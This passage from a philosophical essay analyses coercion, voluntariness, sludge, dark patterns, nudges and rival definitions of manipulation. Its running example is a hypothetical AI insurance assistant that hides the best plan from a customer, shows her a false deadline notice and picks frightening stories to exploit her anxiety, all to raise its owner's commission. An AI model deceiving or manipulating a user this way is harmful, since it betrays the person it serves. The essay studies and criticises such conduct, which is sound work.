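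According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thought that the right baseline depends on what is at issue. Mitchell Berman goes further and doubts that there is a single concept of coercion. Kiener distinguishes three uses of the word, for threats that wrongfully interfere with someone, threats that reduce her blame for what she does, and threats that invalidate her consent. A threat to break a man's window may wrong him without excusing a killing he commits in response or invalidating a contract he signs because of it.

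This division seems better than choosing one definition for every purpose. The police officer's threat can count as coercive even if it is justified, but the wrongfulness of the pressure matters a great deal when we ask whether a signature binds the signer.

### Choices that others rightfully narrow

People can have few options even when nobody has threatened them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick discusses a worker, Z, who must take an unpleasant job or starve. Nozick says Z works voluntarily as long as everyone whose choices left him in this position "acted voluntarily and within their rights".

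Nozick supports this with an example about marriage. Twenty-six men and twenty-six women all want to marry, and everyone agrees on how desirable each person is. The most desirable man and woman marry each other, then the next two, and so on down to the last pair, who can marry each other or stay single. Other people's choices have left these two with only one possible partner each, but it would be odd to say that anyone had forced them to marry. Nozick thinks that Z has not been forced either.

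Cohen objected that whether someone is forced to do something depends on what else he could do, regardless of whether other people had a right to remove his alternatives. The justly convicted prisoner is as much a problem for Nozick's view of when someone is forced as for a moralised view of freedom. In *Freedom, Force and Choice*, Olsaretti (1998) traces the libertarian defence of unregulated markets to a moralised definition of voluntariness, alongside the more familiar moralised definition of freedom. Cohen had found Nozick's defence of the market coherent but unconvincing. In *Rescuing Justice and Equality from Libertarianism*, Olsaretti (2013) argues that Cohen's opposition did not go far enough, and elsewhere she argues that libertarians' own commitment to voluntary choice should lead them to reject the free market.

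Olsaretti defines a choice as non-voluntary if someone makes it because they believe their alternatives are unacceptable. Whether an alternative is unacceptable is an objective matter, and Olsaretti's clearest example is going without food, water or shelter. This explains why Nozick's two cases feel different. Staying single may be disappointing, but it doesn't deprive the last couple of anything they need to live. Z's alternative to the job is starvation, so if he takes the job only to avoid starving, his choice is non-voluntary. If he would have taken the job anyway, his choice is voluntary.

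In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Colburn (2008) recounts two examples that Olsaretti uses to distinguish voluntariness from freedom. Daisy wants to leave her desert city but stays because she knows she would die on the way. She is free to leave, since nobody prevents her, but her choice to stay is not voluntary. Wendy's city is surrounded by an impassable fence, but she is happy there and wouldn't leave even if she could. She is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily.

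Colburn then shows that whether people act voluntarily depends partly on what they believe. A robber points an empty gun at Hilda, a bank manager, and she opens the safe because she thinks the gun is loaded. She acts non-voluntarily, even though she could safely have refused. Another manager, Grace, wrongly believes that the gun is empty and opens the safe because she dislikes her employers. The robber would have shot her if she had refused, but she acts voluntarily. Colburn concludes that to act voluntarily, people need to be well informed about their options and to have acceptable ones. In a reply also titled *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Olsaretti accepts this point. She resists his second proposal, that an alternative should count as unacceptable only if it would seriously harm the person choosing. Colburn wants that limit because, without it, someone who saves a drowning baby and thinks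 every other course morally unacceptable would count as acting non-voluntarily, which seems strange.

Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, replies on the libertarians' behalf that if they adopted Olsaretti's definition, they would have to treat as unenforceable every contract that someone signed because she thought she had no acceptable alternative. That would include most agreements between very poor people, who would then find it harder to borrow money or start a business. He adds that libertarians would still not have to support a welfare state, because letting someone starve isn't interfering with her, while taxing other people is. His argument gives us a good reason to separate whether a choice is voluntary from whether courts should enforce the resulting contract, but no reason to think that Z takes his job voluntarily.

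### An adequate range of options

Joseph Raz gave a broader account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), arguing that an autonomous person needs certain mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Someone may have plenty of independence and still lack options. In one of Raz's examples, a man has fallen into a pit that contains enough food and water to keep him alive. Nobody interferes with him, but his only choices are trivial ones, such as when to eat and when to sleep.

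Raz proposed a test, based on human capacities, for whether a person's range of options is adequate. People have innate drives to move about, use their senses and imagination, form attachments and occupy their minds. Their options should allow them to exercise all these capacities throughout their lives, and also to leave any of them undeveloped.

Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, doubts that this test is demanding enough. An Old Order Amish community gives its members ways to move, think and love, but he thinks it clearly fails to support autonomy. The test also overlooks differences between people. A man who has built his life around a family farm may need that way of life to remain possible, and many other occupations would be a poor substitute. Wall calls such options "vital". He adds that an adequate range of options may fall short of the best one. If someone already has enough options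 and we could add another that would engage him, we have some reason to do so, though the burden on others may outweigh it.

Nadia probably has an adequate range of plans in case C, even with one missing. On Raz's test, the assistant's omission might not deprive her of anything that matters to autonomy. Wall can say that she has lost something, and the loss would be greater if only the missing plan covered a specialist who had treated her for years.

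Wall also questions whether interference by other people is worse for autonomy than bad luck. Suppose a stranger tells a driver that her car will probably suffer damage if she parks in a certain spot. She takes this as a threat, then learns that he is warning her about builders working overhead. Wall sees little reason to think that her options have improved. He suggests that the warning may constrain her more than a threat would, because people have some reason to resist unjust threats but none to resist falling bricks.

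The usual answer is that a threat subjects her to another person's will. Wall replies that circumstances can also make people act against their own will, and that a justified threat, such as one made to stop a man beating someone up, is better described as enforcing morality. He accepts that unjustified interference does some extra damage because it sours the relationship between the people involved, which makes the remaining options worse too. The damage is large if a spouse or an employer interferes, but very small if a stranger or a distant government does. He thinks we can plan around most wrongful laws as we do around natural obstacles.

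Wall asks only how much a lost option reduces someone's well-being by reducing her autonomy. He accepts that people rightly resent wrongful interference even when it removes options they never cared about. His argument therefore can't show that the ten steps in case D are no more wrongful than a storm that brings down the phone lines. His comparison with natural obstacles also works best when the interference is predictable. He says that the rule of law makes bad laws easier to bear because people can anticipate them, but Nadia may not discover the ten steps until she tries to leave.

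### Arranging the situation

One person can also control what another does without threatening or misleading her. In a 1978 article on manipulation, Joel Rudinow described a malingerer who wants to get into a psychiatric ward. The staff see through his act, but he arranges matters so that they have no acceptable alternative to admitting him. They know what he is doing, and their judgement is sound.

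The political scientist William Riker coined the word "heresthetic" for this sort of skill in politics. A heresthetician wins by setting up the situation so that others go along with him, whether or not he has persuaded them. Riker's 1986 book *The Art of Political Manipulation* includes a case from ancient Rome. The Senate had to decide what to do with the freedmen of a consul who had died in suspicious circumstances. The largest group wanted to acquit them, a second to banish them and a third to execute them. If the senators had voted first on guilt, the second and third groups would have combined to convict. Pliny the Younger, who favoured acquittal, got the Senate to vote on all three proposals at once, so that the largest group would win. His plan failed when the leader of the third group gave up on execution and supported banishment.

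These cases don't fit Raz's contrast between coercion, which changes a person's options, and manipulation, which distorts how she chooses among them. The malingerer and Pliny both act on the situation, but many people would call them manipulative. It is less clear that Pliny wronged anyone. His opponents could see what he had done to the procedure and defeated him by adjusting their votes. Someone who draws up a list of options for a customer has similar power over the agenda, but the customer can't counter an omission she doesn't know about.

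### Added effort

Cass Sunstein calls what the company does in case D "sludge". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines this as deliberately making an action more difficult than necessary in order to discourage people from choosing it. An insurer may need to check that the person cancelling really is Nadia, and perhaps to warn her that she will have no cover from midnight. If those checks and warnings account for three of the ten steps, the other seven are sludge, provided that the company added them to discourage her from cancelling. The fact that buying took only one step doesn't by itself show that the extra steps are sludge, since cancelling may require checks that buying doesn't.

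The ten steps obstruct Nadia's attempt to leave, but they don't coerce her in Wertheimer's sense, because she can reasonably be expected to complete them. How badly they obstruct a customer depends on her circumstances. A healthy customer with a free afternoon loses some time, while one in hospital may be unable to complete the steps at all.

The choice of baseline matters here too. If every insurer required ten steps, Nadia's insurer would not be interfering with her compared with what normally happens. A company could stop any obstacle from counting as interference by keeping it in place long enough, just as the slave owner made his beatings part of the normal course of events. The moral baseline avoids this problem, but only once we know what insurers owe to customers who want to leave. Zimmerman's question about what she could do without the other party's intervention is easier to answer.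 She could have left in three steps if the company had not added seven unnecessary ones.

Sludge is one kind of dark pattern, an interface design that leads users to decisions they would not otherwise make, usually to the provider's benefit. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), by the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz, reports two large online experiments that measured the effect of such designs. In the first, American adults completed a survey about privacy and then learned that the researchers had signed them up for a paid data-protection plan with a free trial period. In one group, which could simply accept or decline, about 11% accepted. In a second, which saw mild dark patterns such as a recommended "accept" button with no equally direct way to decline, about 26% accepted. In a third, which saw more aggressive ones, people who tried to decline had to sit through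 several screens about identity theft, and about 42% of the group accepted.

Raising the monthly price made little difference to how many people signed up, which suggests that the design led many of them to sign up. The mild version provoked far less backlash than the aggressive one, and less educated participants were especially susceptible to the mild version. Because the first experiment combined several tactics, it can't show how much of the effect came from added effort. The second experiment tested tactics separately, and obstruction was among the most effective, along with hidden information and trick questions.

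Both experiments tested the same invented service on people who had come to answer a survey. They measured sign-ups, whereas Nadia is trying to leave. But the participants who faced obstruction were also trying to say no, and the results make it hard to argue that a few extra screens don't affect people's choices.

### A plan that Nadia never sees

In case C, Nadia could have bought the missing plan, a better one that the insurer sells elsewhere, but she had no way of deciding to because she couldn't consider it. A theorist who counts only physical prevention would say that she still has the option. Wall discusses the opposite case, in which someone deliberates carefully among several options but later discovers that only one was ever open to him. Wall thinks this person's choice lacked something important, because autonomy depends partly on what a person could have done had he decided differently.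 An option Nadia can't consider gives her no more control over her life than one that exists only in her mind.

Colburn's argument about beliefs also applies to Nadia. Suppose she needs an expensive drug to stay alive, and the only plan on the list that covers it is the one that pays the commission. She buys that plan because she thinks she would otherwise go without the drug. Even though a good alternative is on sale elsewhere, on Olsaretti's definition she buys the plan non-voluntarily, just as Hilda opened the safe non-voluntarily. If the list contained several acceptable plans, her choice would be voluntary, but the assistant would still have obstructed it by keeping the best plan from her.

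Whether leaving out an option interferes with someone's choice depends on what the speaker claims to provide. A baker who doesn't mention a better bakery down the road hides nothing from his customers, because they don't expect him to compare local bakeries. Similarly, if the assistant presents itself as one insurer's shop, Nadia knows that other plans exist and that she must look for them elsewhere. But if it claims to compare the whole market, she has good reason to stop looking once she has read the list, so the omission ends a search that might have found the plan. Under Zimmerman's test, the assistant fails to help her in the first case and actively prevents her from doing better in the second.

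Nadia will at least notice the ten steps in case D, so she can complain about them or warn her friends. In case C she may pay for the wrong plan for years and recommend the assistant to everyone she knows.

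## Interference with how a person decides: accounts of manipulation

The false notice in case E and the true but frightening hospital stories in case F do not change Nadia's options. Many people would call both manipulation, but philosophers define the word in many ways, and some definitions fit one case better than the other.

Philosophers often test their definitions of manipulation on Iago, the villain of Shakespeare's *Othello*. Iago poses as a friend to his commander, Othello, while convincing him that his wife Desdemona is unfaithful. He leaves her handkerchief where it will look like proof. Othello believes him and kills her. Iago is so plainly a manipulator that a definition that left him out would clearly be wrong. It is harder to find one that also covers nagging, guilt trips and charm.

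### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues hold that all manipulation is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Iago's plan, for example, would fail if Othello knew about it. This account also fits misdirection, gaslighting (making someone doubt her own judgement) and the many tricks that exploit fast, automatic thinking.

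The definition also separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, since a persuader and a robber both need the other person to understand what they are telling her. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, explains why it is hard to separate them in any other way. If someone willingly goes along with an influence she can see, it is hard to say what is wrong with it, and if she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Anyone who holds that manipulation is always hidden avoids this dilemma.

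But people often manipulate each other openly. A teenager who nags his parents for a new phone doesn't hide what he is doing or why. Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, describes a father, Mike, who thinks his daughter Janice should save her money instead of going to Brazil. He spends a weekend telling her that the country is dangerous and that her parents will be sick with fear. Janice feels so guilty that she cancels, though she may know exactly what he is doing. In a nastier case, which Klenk takes from Moti Gorin, two colleagues are competing for a promotion and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises the pleasures of drunkenness until she relapses.

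Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that if Janice couldn't resist the guilt, Mike coerced her, and if she could, she considered what he said and acted on a bad reason, as people often do without being manipulated. Neither description fits her very well, because Mike hasn't made any threat that leaves her without a reasonable alternative, and he repeats himself all weekend to wear her down, not to give her something to consider.

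On another account, manipulators hide their intentions, even if their influence is obvious. Radim Belohrad claims that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Gregory Whitfield requires only that they can plausibly deny their real intentions. Both proposals cover Iago and a salesman who poses as an impartial adviser, but not the teenager, whose parents know exactly what he wants.

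Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, whether someone is a manipulator depends on how alert the target is. Suppose a car salesman flatters a customer's pride and she sees through it. By this definition he hasn't manipulated her, but Klenk thinks whether he is a manipulator should depend on what he does. Klenk worries, too, that governments that accepted the definition would try to educate the public when they ought to be restraining manipulators. The objection about alertness is less damaging than the cases of open manipulation, because we can still blame the salesman for trying to manipulate her, just as we can blame a liar whom nobody believes.

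The view is easier to defend for online influence. Klenk imagines Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has no plans to have children. As she approaches thirty, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why they are there and tries to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts. Klenk counts this as open manipulation. In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) suggest an opponent might answer that a person can know in general that a company is trying to influence her without being aware of it when it affects her. That may be true of Zaire, but it is hard to believe of the teenager's parents. Barnhill seems right that manipulators often act covertly but that covertness doesn't define manipulation.

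### Bypassing reason

Perhaps Iago and Mike both bypass the other person's reason, Iago by stealth and Mike by guilt. The clearest example would be subliminal advertising as people commonly imagine it, in which a flashed message makes someone buy a drink without thinking about it. Advertising probably doesn't work like that, and neither does ordinary manipulation. Janice thinks about her trip before she cancels it, and Othello draws conclusions from the handkerchief.

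A looser version counts any non-rational influence as manipulation. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp proposed something like this in their account of psychological manipulation, which works by changing mental processes other than those involved in understanding. Janice's guilt fits, but so do many harmless appeals to emotion. A graphic film about texting while driving may frighten drivers who already know the facts. Someone who invokes the Golden Rule asks a listener to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end. Barnhill compares two people who flirt. A nurse gets a stubborn heart patient to take his medicine by asking whether he is going to make her beg, and someone else flirts while asking for a date. Neither adds to the other person's understanding, but Barnhill thinks only the nurse is being manipulative.

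The best reply is that emotions can be rational. Fear is a sensible response to danger, as anger is to injustice, so a frightening film about a real danger may help drivers to reason well. This is plausible, but we then need a way to tell which emotions fit the facts, and the idea of bypassing reason doesn't provide one.

Gorin attacks the view from the opposite side by arguing that manipulators can use good arguments. He describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment but discovers that her voters do. She gives them sound arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. Jongepier and Klenk think that she manipulates the voters because she treats them purely as instruments. It isn't obvious that this is manipulation. If the voters wanted to know whether the environment needs protecting, she has helped them find out. If they voted for her because they assumed she would act on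 her own arguments, she may have deceived them about her plans, and that would explain what is wrong without appealing to her motives for using good arguments.

Gorin also distinguishes two ways of judging whether someone's reason is working properly. We can ask how well she reasons from the information she has, or how well she responds to the reasons there actually are. The travellers who believed the man at the fork and drove to Minsk did well by the first test and badly by the second. A simple lie counts as interfering with reason only by the second test.

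### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

In a 1996 paper, Robert Noggle defined manipulation by the state of mind the manipulator is trying to produce. He compared beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. In the ideal settings, a person attends to beliefs that are true and relevant, her desires match what she thinks she has most reason to do, and her emotions draw her attention to what matters most in the situation. Someone acts manipulatively when he tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals. Iago works on all three, giving Othello a false belief, unwarranted jealousy and a desire for revenge.

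Noggle can therefore distinguish manipulative appeals to emotion from other ones. A person who describes starving children vividly so that her listener cares about them as much as he should is doing what Noggle calls "non-rational counseling". In Barnhill's counterpart to the guilt trip, Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Mike again spends the weekend making her feel guilty, this time by telling her that what she did was wrong and that she should return the money. The method and the emotion are much the same, but Janice now has something to feel guilty about.

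Two of Barnhill's other cases involve the smell of baking. A woman selling her house bakes cookies before an open day so that the smell will make visitors more inclined to buy the house. A baker puts fresh cookies by an open window to tempt people into the shop. Barnhill thinks only the first is manipulation. This makes sense on Noggle's approach, since the smell is relevant to whether the cookies are worth buying but not to whether the house is.

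Barnhill accepts most of this but thinks the definition is too broad. In two fictional cases, a president is unsure whether to approve torture and start a war. In one, his vice-president flatters his image of himself as a man who makes tough decisions. In the other, a political adviser tells him that looking tough will get him re-elected. Both give him a poor reason to go ahead, but Barnhill thinks that only the vice-president manipulates him, because the adviser merely appeals to his self-interest. She therefore adds a condition that the influence must make someone fall short of ideals in ways that are typically against that person's interests, or likely to be against them in the circumstances. The word "typically" allows the nurse's flirtation to count as manipulation even though her patient benefits from the medicine. It isn't usually in anyone's interest to make medical decisions because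 of a flirtation.

Pressure is a problem for both versions. If a man will sulk for a week unless his wife cancels dinner with her friends, she has a good reason to cancel. As Jongepier and Klenk point out, people who apply pressure often rely on the other person to respond sensibly to it. The wife's belief that he will sulk is true, and there is nothing wrong with wanting a pleasant week.

### Whose standard decides what is faulty

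Anyone who defines manipulation by faulty states of mind has to say what standard makes a state faulty. Noggle's 1996 paper uses the influencer's own standard. So does Claudia Mills, who describes a manipulator as someone who disguises reasons he knows are bad as good ones. Others, including Jason Hanna, think the state must actually be faulty.

Jongepier and Klenk give two advantages of the influencer's standard. It makes manipulation parallel to lying, since a liar tells people what he himself believes to be false. It also lets us identify manipulation without first settling which emotions and desires are objectively correct.

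This standard misses manipulators who are sincere. In a later version of the guilt trip, which Klenk quotes, Janice is going to New York, and Mike really believes the city is too dangerous. He also thinks she ought to feel extremely guilty for worrying her parents. Under this standard he isn't manipulating her, because he is correcting her feelings to match what he thinks she should feel, but most people would say that he is. The standard also implies that self-righteous people find it harder than others to be manipulative, which would be strange.

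An objective standard classifies Mike's case correctly but has difficulty when someone plants a true belief by accident. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, asks us to suppose that Desdemona really has been unfaithful and that Iago doesn't know it. Iago is still trying to plant a falsehood, but the belief he plants is true. Othello could still complain about how he came to hold it.

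According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill suspects that we use the word "manipulation" inconsistently here. Klenk usefully recommends separating what the influencer does from what happens to the other person. Iago's own standard seems the right one for judging his conduct, because he would be attempting the same thing whether or not Desdemona was faithful. But Mike's opinion doesn't settle whether Janice has ended up with more guilt than her holiday deserves. Klenk would go further and drop the idea of a faulty state when asking whether someone has been the victim of manipulation. He would ask instead whether an injustice, such as Iago's scheming, explains how the person came to think or act as she did.

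### Pressure short of coercion

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), one of the first long philosophical discussions of manipulation, Faden, Beauchamp and Nancy King instead place manipulation between persuasion, which doesn't control the person, and coercion, which is extremely hard to resist. Their example is a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he should take it, but he agrees because he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult.

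The view that manipulation is pressure short of coercion explains what nagging, peer pressure and threats to sulk have in common. It doesn't explain why Iago counts as manipulating Othello, since he puts Othello under no pressure to believe him. Most writers who discuss manipulative pressure accept this and claim only that such pressure is one kind of manipulation.

Even the narrower claim needs a limit, because a library that fines people for returning books late puts resistible pressure on them but doesn't manipulate them. Joel Rudinow, who invented the example of the malingerer trying to get into a psychiatric ward, suggests that pressure is manipulative only if it is aimed at a supposed weakness in the other person. The doctor relies on the patient being easily intimidated, whereas the library doesn't rely on any particular weakness in its borrowers.

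Under Rudinow's full definition, which also covers trickery, a manipulator tries to influence someone either by deceiving her or by playing on a supposed weakness. This handles far more cases than any of the definitions above, but it doesn't explain why one word should cover two such different things. Patricia Greenspan proposes that manipulation combines elements of coercion and deception. Many manipulators do use both, for example by exaggerating how much a teenager's friends will despise him if he won't smoke. But the friends might pressure him without exaggerating anything, and a conjurer's misdirection involves no pressure.

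### Mistakes and reasons

Noggle's Mistake Account (2025) tries to cover both trickery and pressure by defining manipulation as influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake. A trickster causes a faulty belief, desire or emotion, as in Noggle's earlier theory. Someone who applies manipulative pressure causes akrasia, or weakness of will, in which a person acts against her own better judgement. The doctor's patient might judge that he ought to refuse the drug, but take it because he can't face the doctor's displeasure. Michael Cholbi had already suggested that manipulators can wear down a person's resistance to temptation until she forms intentions that don't reflect what she values, which would explain why some people nag for hours.

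The account depends on the claim that people who give in to manipulative pressure are weak-willed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this claim as an open question. In one of Barnhill's cases, a couple are discussing whether to take the family camping. The partner who wants to go suddenly asks the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?" They cheer, and the other partner agrees to avoid disappointing them. Once the children are cheering, agreeing may well be the best decision, and the reluctant partner may know it. Barnhill calls this manipulation even though nobody has made a mistake.

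Noggle could reply that this is manipulation of a situation, like Pliny's choice of voting procedure in the Senate. Barnhill sets her own camping case aside on similar grounds. The reply is less convincing for nagging. Parents who buy a phone to stop their child's nagging may also be choosing sensibly, and nagging is the sort of pressure that the Mistake Account needs to explain. Noggle would have to say either that these parents overvalue a quiet evening or that their child has merely driven a hard bargain.

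Massimo Renzo, also writing in 2025, agrees that manipulators lead people astray, but on his account they do so by intentionally interfering with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The manipulator relies on her ability to think and act rather than bypassing it. Iago, for example, needs Othello to examine the evidence, draw a conclusion and kill Desdemona. The part about wrong reasons also covers the nurse, whose patient has good reason to take his medicine but takes it because she flirted with him.

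Critics ask which reasons count. Suppose a woman is about to spend her savings on a holiday, and her brother makes her feel guilty until she gives the money to a sick aunt. By drawing her attention away from her own good and towards what may be morally better, he has made her fall short of her reasons of self-interest, but he may have brought her closer to following her moral reasons. Renzo's emphasis on her own efforts suggests asking what she was trying to work out. If she was already wondering what she owed her aunt, an honest reminder would help her, but exaggerating the aunt's poverty would interfere with her attempt to answer that question. This won't settle every case, since people often start deliberating before they know which considerations matter to them.

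### Indifference to reasons

Noggle's 1996 theory and Renzo's require the manipulator to intend that someone go wrong. Many manipulators seem to have no such intention. A salesman wants the sale, and he would be glad if his customer bought the right car for the right reasons. Marcia Baron suggests that manipulators may simply be reckless about how they get what they want. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who pay her less attention than she thinks they should. The gifts make them feel guilty, and it is plausible that Joan is being manipulative without consciously meaning to cause guilt.

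Klenk builds a definition around this sort of indifference. One person acts manipulatively towards another if and only if:

- he aims to get her to do, think or feel something by some method; and
- he disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

On Klenk's account, a manipulator chooses his method because it works, and would have chosen it even if it had revealed no reasons to the other person. He need not be aware of this, and he may even know that the other person has excellent reasons to do as he wants. Parents who trick a small child into bed may be thinking of the child's good, but Klenk counts the trick as manipulation if they don't care whether it helps the child see why sleep is important.

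Klenk compares manipulators to bullshitters in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar cares about the truth enough to want to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Klenk first called manipulation "careless" influence, but he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word made people think of someone lazy. Since manipulators often plan meticulously, he now calls his theory the indifference view.

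This definition covers both hidden and open manipulation, and it offers a way out of the dilemma that made the hidden-influence account attractive. A robber wants his victim to see that she has a reason to hand over her purse, because his threat won't work otherwise. A manipulator might give a reason if it worked, but he would just as readily use a scent or a feeling of guilt.

Sincere Mike is a harder case than Klenk allows. Klenk says his definition correctly counts the guilt trip as manipulation. But if Mike thinks his fear really is a reason for Janice to stay at home, he may be trying, however clumsily, to make her see that reason. To decide whether he is manipulating her, we would need to know whether he would have stopped if he had realised that he was making her feel guilty without showing her any reason to stay.

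A more serious worry is that the definition includes too much. The man who wears cologne on a date probably isn't asking himself whether it reveals reasons to like him. In case A, the assistant tells Nadia that a plan doesn't cover a drug she takes. If the owner had discovered that such facts increase his commission, and would have shown her anything else that did, then under this definition he would be manipulating her by telling her something true that she needs to know. Most people would call this honest salesmanship with a selfish motive. Klenk can reply that manipulation isn't wrong by definition, so he isn't accusing the owner of wrongdoing. That reply protects the theory, but people who want to know which influences to object to will then need a further test.

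Jongepier and Klenk raise the possibility that manipulation occurs only where the influencer owes the other person some care about her reasons. The owner of an assistant that claims to give advice probably owes such care, while the man with the cologne probably doesn't. This restriction would make the definition fit ordinary speech better, but the definition would then depend on a view about what people owe each other, and Klenk wants to identify manipulation without relying on such a view.

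### A cluster of features

After so many counterexamples, some philosophers have concluded that no definition will work. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulation is connected with pressure, shrewdness, deception, ulterior motives and many other things, but that none of them is necessary or sufficient for it. Barnhill finds this view tempting, although she proposes a definition of her own.

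Shlomo Cohen (2025), who is not the G. A. Cohen who criticised Nozick, has developed the idea into a full theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, manipulation is a cluster concept, and we apply it to cases that sufficiently resemble the clearest examples. What holds the cluster together is a metaphor that Cohen calls "mechanification", the thought of operating a person as if she were a machine. An influence fits the metaphor better the more it has of the following features:

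- The influencer intends to work the other person in this mechanical way.
- He gets into her head.
- He exploits her psychological vulnerabilities.
- The influence isn't transparent.
- It has effects that she doesn't want.
- It departs from what people would expect in the situation.

Some of these features come in degrees, and an influence can be manipulative even if it lacks several of them. The teenager's nagging, for example, is entirely transparent, but it exploits his parents' limited patience.

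Cohen's theory handles most of the examples that caused problems for rival theories, but he accepts that it draws no sharp line between manipulation and other influence. It also covers kind influences that many people wouldn't call manipulative, such as using non-rational means to calm someone's insecurities so that a conversation can go smoothly. He concludes that manipulation isn't inherently bad.

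We may not need an agreed definition of manipulation to judge particular cases. In later work, Barnhill recommends identifying the specific feature of an influence that made someone complain of manipulation, then asking whether that feature is objectionable. This seems a sensible way to deal with borderline cases. The rival definitions are still useful here because each describes a feature that people complain about.

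### The false notice and the hospital stories

Suppose the assistant's owner chose both the false notice in case E and the stories in case F because they increase sales. (Whether a program could manipulate Nadia without anyone intending it is a separate question.) The table shows how each account would classify the two cases.

| Account of manipulation | Case E: the false notice | Case F: the hospital stories |
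|---|---|---|
| **Hidden influence** | Yes. She doesn't know that the deadline is invented. | Yes, if she doesn't know that the assistant chose the stories because she is anxious and couldn't easily find out. |
| **Bypassing reason** | Yes, if reason must respond to the actual facts. No, if it need only work well with the information she has. | Yes, if fear takes over from thought. No, if it helps her to think about a real risk. |
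| **Faulty state of mind, by the influencer's standard** | Yes. The owner knows that the notice is false. | Yes, if the owner thinks the stories will frighten her more than the risk deserves. |
| **Faulty state of mind, by an objective standard** | Yes. Her belief is false. | Yes, if her fear is in fact greater than the risk deserves. |
| **Faulty state of a kind typically against her interests** | Yes. False beliefs about deadlines usually lead to bad purchases. | Yes, if the fear is excessive, since excessive fear usually leads to bad decisions. |
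| **Pressure short of coercion** | Yes. Waiting appears to have a cost. | Probably not. The stories attach no penalty to refusing. |
| **Mistake Account** | Yes. She is mistaken about how long she has. | Yes, if the stories give her an excessive fear or make her buy against her better judgement. |
| **Exploiting her agency so that she falls short of her reasons** | Yes. The owner uses her wish to save money to rush her. | Yes, if the owner means fear to distort her judgement, even if she ends up with a suitable plan. |
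| **Indifference to whether the method reveals reasons** | Yes. The owner chose the notice for its effect on sales. | Yes, because the owner chose the stories in the same way. |
| **Cluster of features** | Yes. The notice is deceptive and plays on her fear of missing out. | Probably a clear case, since the assistant detects and exploits her anxiety. |

The accounts largely agree that case E is manipulation, because the notice is false and the owner knows it. This is hidden from Nadia, and the notice gives her a belief that is false by anyone's standard. She thinks she has a reason to hurry when she has none. Some philosophers would call a simple lie deception rather than manipulation, but the notice also creates a sense of urgency that nothing in her situation justifies. The only version that clearly excludes case E is the one on which reason works properly as long as she draws sensible conclusions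 from what she has read, and that version would also exclude much of what Iago does.

In case F the stories are true, so the verdict depends on facts about Nadia and the owner that the case doesn't specify. Suppose the assistant told Nadia that it had chosen the stories because she seemed anxious. Its influence would no longer be hidden, but her fear might be just as excessive. Or suppose that she was about to leave herself with hospital bills she could never pay, and that the stories made her take the danger as seriously as she should. Her fear would then be appropriate by an objective standard. Klenk would still call the owner's conduct manipulative, because the owner would have shown her the stories even if they had exaggerated the danger.

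## Influence that leaves every option open: defaults, framing and selected truths

In case B, the assistant only preselects a plan, which Nadia can change with one click. It leaves every plan on her screen, tells her nothing false and doesn't pressure her. Employers, doctors, shops and governments steer people in similarly gentle ways, often with good intentions, but many people still feel uneasy.

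### How defaults, order and framing work

A default is what happens if someone does nothing. If an employer enrols new staff in a pension and lets them opt out, more of them usually save than if they have to opt in, even though either choice takes only a tick on a form. One possible reason is that changing a default takes some effort, including the effort of deciding. People may also read the default as a recommendation, or come to think of the preselected option as theirs and feel that switching means giving something up.

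These explanations matter morally. A woman who keeps the default pension scheme because she thinks her employer probably picked a sensible one has exercised some judgement, unlike a man who never gets round to reading the form. If her employer is trustworthy, she has reasoned well. Nadia may reason in the same way, since health plans are confusing and she could easily assume that the assistant preselected this one because of something she told it.

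The order of options affects choice mainly by directing attention. People tend to look hardest at the first few items on a list and often stop when they find one that will do. Nadia can choose the plan listed eighth, but she may never read that far. Cafeteria managers can use the same tendency by putting salads at eye level and chips on a lower shelf.

Framing means describing the same facts in different words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that it has a 90% survival rate than a 10% fatality rate. In a 1982 study by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery carried a risk of dying within weeks but gave a better chance of living for five years. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman later reported that 18% chose radiation when given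 the chances of surviving, and 44% chose it when given equivalent figures for the chances of dying.

A patient who is told that 90% survive can work out that 10% die, so a doctor who gives either figure hides nothing from her. But she may not do the subtraction, or she may do it and still find the word "die" more frightening. She may also take the doctor's choice of words as a hint about what the doctor would do.

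### How large the effects are

Moral arguments about nudges often assume that nudges work. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined 447 measured effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. An effect that large on IQ would raise the average score by about six and a half points.

The average is probably too high because of publication bias. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that doesn't. Mertens and colleagues found signs of this bias. Correcting for moderate bias lowered their average to 0.31, and correcting for severe bias lowered it to 0.08.

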